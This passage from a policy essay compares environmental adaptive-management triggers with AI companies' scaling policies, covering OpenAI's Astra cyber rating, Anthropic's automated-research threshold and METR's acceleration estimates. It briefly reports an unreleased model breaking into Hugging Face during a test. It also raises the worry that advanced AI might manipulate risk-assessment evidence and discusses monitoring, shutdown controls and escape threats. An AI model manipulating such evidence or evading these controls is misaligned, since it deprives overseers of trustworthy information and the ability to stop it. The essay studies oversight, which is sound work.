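Whether AI is accelerating its own development falls between these cases. A company can safely run small experiments on its own work, for example by giving its engineers AI tools for some tasks and not for others. But faster work on individual tasks doesn't show how fast the whole field is moving. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

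Waiting for the overall pace to change is riskier. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers, among other things, a doubling of the rate of progress. If a company needs a year of measurements to confirm the doubling, it will have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate before it acts. It could then stop its research systems, but it could not unlearn the methods they had discovered, and competitors might have found the same methods.

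The measurements may also become less reliable, for a reason that has no parallel in counting fish. Anthropic warns that AI systems at this level might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

Anthropic's threshold partly allows for the delay because it applies if the company observes *or expects* the doubling, though forecasts leave more room for argument than measurements do. Anthropic also suggests it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for less demanding safeguards. A company could then compare its forecasts with what happened at each early threshold, when mistakes would still do fairly little harm, and correct its forecasts before reaching the later thresholds.

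### Where the comparison with rivers breaks down

Public agencies act under statutes they can't rewrite, though an agency that finds the Endangered Species Act inconvenient can delay applying it or interpret it generously. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose policy changes for the board to approve. Legislation has narrowed this difference somewhat, and GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on company frameworks. But such laws can carry over the companies' choice of goals.

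Models also change much faster than rivers. After a 16-year experiment on salmon, the river would probably still be similar enough for managers to use the result. An AI company may replace its model within months, and what it learned about the old model's capabilities may not apply to the new one. Fast change does help with filters, because the company can find a weakness, fix it and test the fix quickly.

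The most serious difference is that the company owns both the activity and most of the data. Outsiders can't count the dangerous requests a filter missed the way they can count fish below a dam. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and discloses where it has redacted them, which it may do for reasons that include protecting trade secrets and public safety. Its policy requires outside review of the full report only in some cases, such as when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the redactions leave readers unable to judge its conclusions.

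These differences weaken the comparison, but the New Zealand salmon farms show that a private company can learn by trial under strict conditions. One farm could begin with 3,000 tonnes of feed a year. It could raise the limit by at most 1,000 tonnes at a time, after at least three years at the existing limit, so it would need at least nine years to reach its ceiling of 6,000 tonnes. An independent person would write the annual report, a panel of experts would review it, and the local council would have to approve any increase. If the water or seabed deteriorated too far, the company would have to cut the feed or remove fish.

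An AI company could copy the stages by giving a model to more users, or relaxing its restrictions, only after good results at the previous stage. It could not provide the council's independence by itself. The four conditions for a trial also carry over, because they depend on the harm and the available evidence, whoever makes the decision. But a company that chose its own goal, holds the data and profits from the release should have to meet a higher standard of proof, by showing that those conditions hold before the trial begins.

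## Writing a trigger that forces a decision

After a company decides which questions it can leave to experience, it still has to write down which results will make it act. A full trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, and the action that must follow when it is met. At Glen Canyon, by contrast, enough sand on the riverbed led only to a discussion.

Martin Nie and Courtney Schultz, who study natural resource policy, examined such clauses in *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012). They described triggers as commitments, negotiated beforehand, that specify what an agency will do, and when, if monitoring shows a given result. They looked at three American plans: one for salmon in the Columbia River, one for oil and gas drilling on public land, and a habitat conservation plan. All three lacked important steps of adaptive management. Outsiders had limited power to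 enforce the promised monitoring and responses, and how much they had depended on which laws applied and how specific the triggers were. People also fought over who would do, interpret and pay for the monitoring.

### The parts of a trigger

OpenAI wrote a fairly complete trigger in the summer of 2026, for incidents while it trains and tests its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the arrangement, which has most of what a trigger needs:

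- An indicator, which is the thing someone measures. Here it is the output of a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions.
- A level, the result that counts. Here it is a likely violation of a critical security boundary.
- A deadline, which is 30 minutes.
- A required action, which is to pause the activity.
- People responsible. The system pages the safety, security and research teams.
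- A default, which settles what happens if nobody decides. Staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false are expected to pause the activity.

The default is the unusual part because it makes doubt a reason to stop, but it still relies on someone to respond to the alert. OpenAI had reduced that dependence by November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

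A false alarm under this rule wastes a few hours of work. The triggers in a scaling commitment can delay a product for months, and companies write them more loosely.

The choice of indicator also affects how early a trigger works. OpenAI's scaling commitment, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives two signs that AI self-improvement has reached the highest level. One is a research agent with superhuman ability. The other is that a new generation of model arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. This is a lagging indicator, which shows a change only after it has happened. If "several" means four, OpenAI would have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the condition was met. A lagging indicator can confirm an earlier warning, but it makes a poor trigger by itself.

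### What American judges look for

In many cases, judges have examined whether an adaptive management plan commits the agency to anything. Ruhl and Fischman reviewed the federal case law in 2010 and found that judges often admired the theory but were "underwhelmed" by how agencies applied it. Courts upheld plans for large areas more often than plans for small ones. Even a well-designed procedure did not excuse an agency from showing that its plan would meet the legal standard.

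*Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2016) extended the work to every federal opinion published up to the start of 2015 and identified the practices courts found most deficient. The main defects were unclear objectives and processes, missing thresholds for the monitoring data, and no defined action to take when a threshold was reached. These opinions cover only plans that somebody sued over, so they can't show how common the defects are among all plans.

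Still, courts have ruled for agencies on adaptive management more often than against them, according to *Adaptive Management and NEPA in the Courts* by Hart, Glicksman and Peyronnin. The paper looked mainly at cases under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. When an agency lost, its plan usually lacked one of the elements or described it too vaguely.

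The Army Corps of Engineers lost in court in 2006 over a plan to deepen shipping channels in New York Harbor, where another agency was cleaning up contaminated sediment. The Corps had written monitoring protocols and promised to consider changing how it dredged, but it had no standard for judging the data and proposed no other way of dredging. The Bureau of Land Management won in court in 2014 over a plan for oil and gas drilling near an elk herd in Wyoming. Its plan had seven measurable standards, including the size of the herd and the survival of calves. A team of federal and state officials would check whether the standards were met and could choose from six responses, such as closing unnecessary roads.

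The Wyoming plan is much better, but it would not have forced a decision either. The team would judge whether any change was needed, and could see the herd shrink and still conclude that none was. Hart and colleagues describe the usual test as whether a plan has thresholds at which the agency must *consider* particular actions. That suits NEPA, which regulates how agencies decide and leaves the outcome to them. A company whose commitment met the same test would still be completely free to carry on past its threshold, however clearly the threshold was written.

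An agency that specifies its response in advance can study that response at the start and use it quickly later. Agencies normally need a new environmental study when they substantially change a project, but in a 2011 Montana case the court excused the agency because its original plan had already anticipated the changes. Glicksman and Page (2021), in *Adaptive Management and NEPA*, conclude that agencies that attend carefully to NEPA's requirements can reconcile the law's one-time forecasts with adaptive management.

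An agency can also leave a trigger in place and change what it applies to. The Bureau of Land Management once downgraded the protection of the red tree vole, a small forest rodent, without formally amending its plan. It then prepared a timber sale without the vole surveys the old status would have required. The bureau argued that the plan's adaptive features allowed this. The appeals court disagreed and blocked the sale in 2006, noting that the bureau had earlier rejected the same downgrade because much of the relevant data did not yet exist.

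### The delta smelt

The clearest example of a trigger without an action is a procedure meant to protect California's delta smelt as conditions changed. The smelt is a small fish that lives only in the estuary inland of San Francisco, where the federal and state pumps that send water to farms and cities also draw in fish and kill them. Under the Endangered Species Act, the US Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether the long-term plan for running the pumps would jeopardise the species. In 2005 it concluded that the plan would not, partly because of this procedure.

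The procedure worked like this:

1. Biologists tracked several indicators of danger, such as the number of smelt, their location and how many died at the pumps.
2. When an indicator reached a specified level, a working group of biologists had to meet.
3. The group could recommend a response, such as less pumping.
4. A team of agency managers could accept the recommendation, change it or reject it.

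The plan had indicators, levels and named groups of people, but at the danger level it required only a meeting, so the smelt could have died out even if everyone followed the procedure.

The Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups sued, and in May 2007 Judge Oliver Wanger ruled the Service's conclusion unlawful. As Hart and colleagues note, the protective measures had no "definite, certain, or enforceable criteria or standards". Wanger accepted that the Service could use adaptive management, but ruled that it could not count protections that might never happen as a reason to believe the fish were safe. Later that year he ordered limits on pumping while the Service prepared a new opinion, and in December 2008 the Service concluded that the pumping plan would jeopardise the smelt after all.

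The plan gave the managers discretion because smelt move around, and a rigid rule could have cut off farms' water when no fish were near the pumps. But it could have kept most of that flexibility by giving the managers a week to choose from a list of responses, with a fixed cut in pumping if they chose none.

The default can greatly change how often the fish get protection. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the working group and the managers each judge an alarm correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. If both must agree before pumping falls, they protect the fish in 64 percent of real emergencies (0.8 × 0.8). If pumping falls automatically and both must agree to restore it, they wrongly restore it in 4 percent of emergencies (0.2 × 0.2), so the fish get protection in the other 96 percent.

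The automatic cut also causes more needless losses. When the alarm is false, both groups agree to restore pumping only 64 percent of the time, so 36 percent of false alarms lead to a lasting cut, compared with 4 percent under the original rule. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *M* the harm from failing to act on a real one, and *C* the harm from a needless cut. The automatic cut is better when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*. If only one alarm in ten is real, failing to act has to be more than nine times as harmful as a needless cut. That is debatable when weighing a fish against a water supply, but much easier to believe when weighing a pandemic against a delayed product.

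Courts may now be less willing to examine such plans, at least under NEPA. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. It told judges to defer substantially to agencies about how far an environmental study must go, and said that a flaw in the study doesn't necessarily mean a court should cancel the project. A case like the one over New York Harbor would now be harder to win. *Seven County* doesn't directly weaken the smelt ruling, which rested on the Endangered Species Act. That law forbids federal agencies to jeopardise a species, however thorough their environmental studies are. Judges can still ask whether a promised protection is certain enough to count, though some may become more deferential in these cases too.

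AI companies have rarely had to defend the wording of their commitments in court, though a few states now have laws on the subject. Most of the pressure to write a proper trigger has to come from inside the company.

### A trigger that became a checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on other computers without human help. A model that showed early signs of this ability would have needed the next level of safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require the safeguards.

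Anthropic reasoned that this degree of autonomy is a stage on the way to dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research or escaping human control. It kept a separate threshold for automated AI research, which still called for stronger protection. The argument is plausible, because a model that can repair software for an afternoon may be far from able to keep itself running on the internet while people try to shut it down. Expensive safeguards against something it can't do would achieve little.

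The objection is that the new version, like the smelt plan, requires people to study the problem when the specified level is reached. Further study can be the right response, but the company needs to specify when the study will end and which result would bring the safeguards into force. Otherwise, it can reach the checkpoint and keep evaluating while it releases one model after another. The company may have judged the risk correctly when it made the change and still have weakened the trigger.

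### What three companies require

The leading companies' current policies differ in how much they require at a threshold. OpenAI's framework comes closest to a trigger. OpenAI staff start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. At both the "High" level and the stricter "Critical" level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

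Anthropic's policy has two columns of measures for each threshold, one with its own plans and one with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. The columns differ greatly at the threshold for automated research. The industry column would probably require security at about "SL4", a level defined by the research organisation RAND that is meant to withstand most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's own column contains logging of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, an outside review of its Risk Reports, and ambitious research projects on security, which a company could complete without becoming secure.

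Google DeepMind relies mainly on internal approval. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company must find the case adequate before general release. For models that could speed up AI research, the same approval is required before large-scale internal use.

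| Company | What it must do at the threshold | Who decides | What the policy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Senior leaders, advised by an internal safety group | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, automated research | Carry out its listed plans and get outside review | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Which tests will show that a model has crossed the threshold |
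| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Make a safety case before general release | Internal governance body | What makes a safety case adequate |

Anthropic leaves the tests open because, it writes, AI is changing too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle the matter. There is much truth in that, since companies regularly retire tests that have become too easy. But a company that doesn't know which test it will use in a year can still decide today who must act, how quickly, and what happens if they don't.

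### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework in August 2026. Under the April 2025 text, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

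That summer, during a test of hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still tightening its security when it got the results for a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to every use where the model could take actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until the right safeguards were in place.

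Some training and evaluation of Astra continued because it met the new requirements. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The work had caused "great cost and delays", and monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, judged the safeguards sufficient for release and disclosed that the large run had restarted on 28 August. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

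Whether OpenAI honoured the framework depends on how one reads it. OpenAI could argue that no halt was due in August because it had not yet determined that Astra was at the Critical level, and that it had specified and built the safeguards by the time it did. It could also argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the required standard, so the halt could have ended almost as soon as it began. On a stricter reading, the halt was due once Astra had the abilities, whether or not OpenAI had confirmed them, and all development should have stopped until the company had written down the full standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, describes a pause only for work that did not comply with the new safeguards.

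The stricter reading fits the word "halt" better, but the framework lets OpenAI choose the other one. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Even the safety staff's position was disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remained.

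OpenAI did better than the agencies at Glen Canyon, acting on a suspicion within a day, at real expense and shortly before a launch. It isn't clear how much of this the threshold caused, because OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in. The company also missed its own expectation about the framework, which it was still planning to revise when Astra neared the Critical level. So it decided what a halt meant while a finished product was waiting, which writing a trigger in advance should prevent.

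### A stronger version

The Critical cyber trigger could be rewritten as follows. The numbers are invented, and a company would need to test and defend its own.

| Part | OpenAI's framework | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | All available evidence, judged as a whole | Supervised attacks on the current versions of five widely used, well-protected products, repeated every four weeks during training |
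| Level | Working attacks on "many" hardened systems | Working attacks on two of the five, or a result so unclear that testers can't rule this out within a week |
| Deadline | None for starting the halt | 24 hours after the result |
| Required action | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Stop all training and use of the model, except safety tests on isolated machines, until outside testers confirm that the safeguards meet a standard published beforehand |
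| Person responsible | Senior leaders, on the safety group's advice | The head of security, whom no other executive can overrule during the first 30 days |
| Default | No automatic stop | Access to the model's weights expires after 24 hours unless the head of security certifies that the result was below the level |

Astra's results suggest that this version would have worked, though the choice of indicator matters a great deal. Two successes in OpenAI's own tests, in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas, would have been enough to trigger a decision. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

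Other tests would have given different results. Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI thought the score was inflated, partly because the model had once recalled an old flaw and used it instead of the one it was given. A trigger tied to that benchmark might have stopped a less capable model unnecessarily. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so a trigger tied only to its tests might never have stopped Astra. Using several products and treating unclear results as positive reduces the risk of relying on one bad test, but it also causes more false alarms.

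The stronger version would also have had greater drawbacks for OpenAI. It would have stopped the compliant work that continued through August, some of which probably helped make Astra safer, and it would have kept the model from defenders who wanted to find flaws before attackers did. The exception for safety tests partly addresses the first drawback. The second is harder to address, but a company concerned about it could add an exception for named defenders, as long as it does so before it has a model to sell.

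## Judging whether a threshold has been reached

Even when a trigger is well written, someone has to decide whether a model has met it, and test results are often inconclusive. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof. A company can take the action the trigger requires unless it shows that its model is below the threshold, or it can carry on as before until someone shows that the model is above it.

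### The weapons threshold in May 2025

Anthropic took the cautious approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its policy called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that the model did.

In version 2.1 of its scaling policy, from March 2025, Anthropic committed to showing that each new model was far enough below every threshold. It would map the ways attackers might use the model, test it, check that the tests drew out as much capability as a realistic attacker could, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of testing. If it could not make that case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. The company expected that a model might stay in this state for a long time,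 neither demonstrably close to a threshold nor safely below it.

No test could have settled whether the model had reached the threshold. The threshold compared what a person with basic technical training could achieve with the model, given funding and up to a year, with what the same person could achieve using the online resources of 2023. A faithful trial would take a year and might produce a weapon. If the rule had required proof before acting, Anthropic could have waited indefinitely. Acting early required some security work and filters that sometimes block harmless questions, a minor burden compared with even a small chance of a catastrophe.

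The decision didn't ensure that the safeguards ran everywhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and when it disclosed the gap, it revised its past rating of the weapons risk, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

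### How the AI research threshold changed

The threshold for automated AI research has been much harder to apply, and Anthropic has rewritten it several times. Version 2.1 had two levels, and a model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher level was a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power.

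Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year from 2018 to 2024. Better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8 a year, and improvements made after training a factor of 3, though the last figure was an informal guess. Multiplying the three gives growth of about 35 times a year. The threshold was two years of such growth in one year, which is 35², or roughly 1,000 times.

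Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced lists of required controls with descriptions of the argument a developer should be able to make. It must also have dropped the rule about doubt, because under version 3.4 the threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, and the changelog entries since February don't mention removing the old rule.

There is a reasonable case for the new approach. A company could automate its junior researchers' work and still progress at the old pace because it was limited by computing power or senior staff's judgement. A rule that counts a threshold as reached whenever there is doubt also stops being useful if every new model triggers it. Anthropic had found that specifying controls for future capabilities was "overly rigid".

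The timing supports a less generous reading. In the same month as the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the AI research threshold was becoming difficult. The old rule would have required it to act if it couldn't rule the threshold out, and the rewrite removed that obligation. At the lower level, Anthropic already had the required security and would have needed only to add a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. At the higher level, it would have needed security against theft by states, which it didn't have.

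**Version 3.1 (April 2026).** Five weeks later, Anthropic changed how it would measure the threshold. It described the update as mostly clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent". It makes sense to fix an ambiguous threshold before a model gets close to it. But although outsiders can compare the two published texts, only the company knows its intent, so they can't check whether either text matches it. A company that keeps adjusting its threshold to match its intent can put off finding that a model has reached it, without admitting that the threshold is now higher.

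Version 3.4 (July 2026) addressed the case where AI speeds up progress only enough to offset a slowdown. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools double it back to its old level. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of AI dramatically speeding up its own improvement. If the pace is flat, there may be good reason to expect it to stay flat.

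The counterargument is that the company in this example already relies on AI for half its progress, so it faces some of the dangers the threshold is about, such as AI systems doing much of the research behind safety decisions. If the shortage ended, the pace would jump to double the old level even if the models had not improved further. Anthropic also made the change on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the model assessment in its next Risk Report. The change probably did not affect that report, because the company's overall pace was rising.

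| | Version 2.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to double | The growth rate of effective compute, for the world's most capable model | The rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities |
| Compared with | The average from 2018 to 2024 | Both the rate expected without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate seen without it |
| Cause | Any | Plausibly, in large part, the automation of research |
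| Future trend | No condition | Even greater acceleration must seem likely |
| Forecasts | Count | Count |
| If the evidence is unclear | Act as though the threshold has been passed | No rule |

Most of these differences make the threshold harder to reach. For example, if the fastest extended pace had been 1.3 times the average, a company would now need to reach 2.6 times the average pace instead of 2. The lower threshold is also much more demanding, because a model must now be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, rather than an entry-level researcher. The requirement about what caused the doubling is easy to satisfy, since it need only be *plausible* that automation explains much of it.

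### "Less than a factor of 2"

METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

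A company can be right that its model is below a threshold and still fail to show it. Under the rule in version 2.1, that failure would have been enough to require safeguards.

By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, with models doing too well for the scores to reveal much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk as low. In the public version, the company wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

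METR read the private version and calculated from one of the indicators that the acceleration was 1.97. At that pace, the progress a company would make in a year at a factor of 2 takes about six days longer. "Less than a factor of 2" is accurate for 1.97, but it would also be accurate for 1.1. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. There was therefore little disagreement about the number, and the remaining question was how to treat a result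 so close to the threshold.

### METR's own measurement

On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a more recent estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models and could redact what METR published.

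The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that people can compare models tested on different ones. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

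METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

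The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, depending on the choices made in each. Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The conclusion also depends on which models are in the data. Including unreleased models makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue this from public models alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with both a jump and a faster trend afterwards, and found that a trend 1.63 times as steep as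 the old one fitted quite well. The difference matters because a jump from a larger model may happen only once, whereas a steeper trend means that progress is still faster now.

### The same estimate under two rules

If Anthropic used METR's estimate of 1.9, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the threshold would not be met under the rule "met only if shown above 2", because the interval extends below 2. It would be met under the rule "met unless shown below 2", because the interval also extends above 2. The two rules would also lead to opposite decisions for the July figure of 1.97 unless its margin of error was less than about 0.03.

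If the errors stay in proportion to the estimate, the two rules give different results for estimates between about 1.36 and 2.53. The cautious rule takes effect above the lower figure, because 1.36 × 2.8/1.9 is about 2. The other rule takes effect only above the higher figure, because 2.53 × 1.5/1.9 is about 2.

More data would help only slowly. To show that a pace of 1.9 is below 2, METR would have to shrink the upper half of its interval from 0.9 to less than 0.1, about a ninth of its current size. Such intervals usually narrow with the square root of the number of observations, so METR would need around 81 times as many, and no company produces models that quickly.

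A company could instead ask whether the true figure is more likely to be above or below 2. If it treats the interval as a rough spread of probabilities around 1.9, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 40 percent. On this basis the threshold has probably not been reached, which agrees with what most of the researchers thought about July. But whether to act also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. As with the delta smelt, acting at 40 percent is worthwhile if failing to respond to a real acceleration would do more than 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as much harm as responding to a false one.

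That condition is easy to meet for cheap measures, such as better logging or an outside review. It's less clear that a long halt in development would meet it, since a halt could be very costly if the estimate turned out to be too high. A company could sensibly apply the cautious rule to cheap measures and require stronger evidence for expensive ones, as long as it decided beforehand which were which.

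People also disagree about which baseline the factor of 2 should be measured against. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment. Cotra compared the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and on METR's figures the current pace is about twice that.

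But version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double what Anthropic would expect *today* without significant help from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old level. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also derives 1.7 from METR's estimates. On this reading, the observed acceleration falls short of a doubling, so someone could accept all of METR's central figures and still reject Cotra's conclusion.

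### Why the measurements arrive late

All these figures come from lagging indicators, and averaging over a year adds a further delay. Suppose a company measures its average pace over the previous twelve months, and its pace suddenly doubles. The average is only 1.25 times the old pace after three months, 1.5 times after six months, and 2 times after a full year.

Gradual acceleration can make the error worse. Suppose the pace rises steadily from 1 to 3 over the year. The average for the year is 2, so the company learns that it has reached the threshold only when its pace is already 3.

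Estimates of Anthropic's pace rose in roughly this way during the autumn. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5, in a document published about six weeks earlier, to about 1.7, and then to about 1.9 once the data included newer internal models. Some of the increase probably reflects better data and different methods. Still, anyone who treated the first figure as current would have thought the threshold was further away than it was.

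Leading indicators can give an earlier warning by tracking what goes into the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Using ratings from its models, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. This rapid increase doesn't show how much faster the resulting models are improving.

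Turning such an indicator into a rate of progress requires assumptions. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, for a factor of 9², or 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, the efficiency of algorithms has to grow by a factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in one.

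Researchers would have to speed up more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra used a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If the computing power available for experiments doesn't grow faster, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the speed-up in labour, so tripling the rate would take a ninefold speed-up. If researchers worked twice as fast, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 20 percent faster.

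Cotra thought that by the autumn the speed-up at Anthropic might have to be about tenfold, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff have informally put it at around twelvefold. The agreement is weak evidence, because the model is very simple and, as METR noted in criticising the February survey, it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of question.

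Because Anthropic's threshold also counts an expected doubling, it can take effect before measurements are available. Suppose a company's security work takes six months and the pace is forecast to double in eight. If the company starts work now, based on the forecast, it will finish two months before the doubling. If it waits for the doubling and then for a year of measurements before starting, the safeguards will be eighteen months late.

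Forecasts also have weaknesses. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A company that wants to avoid its threshold can also predict that the acceleration will fade. Doing this repeatedly is harder if the company must record each forecast beforehand and compare it with the result.

### The threshold met on a forecast

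Anthropic declared the threshold met while preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus that it filed with American securities regulators:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
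- On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The basis was its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company wrote that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, which was about the pace at which the company expected its models to improve. The safety document was about one model, which didn't seem close to being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers.

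Anthropic's determination that the threshold had been met is evidence against the suspicion that it changed the wording to keep the threshold permanently out of reach. It made the determination four months after the last revision, even though the evidence would have let it keep waiting. But the prospectus may have influenced the decision. Companies can be sued for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus, which gives them a reason, beyond their safety policy, to disclose that a threshold has been met.

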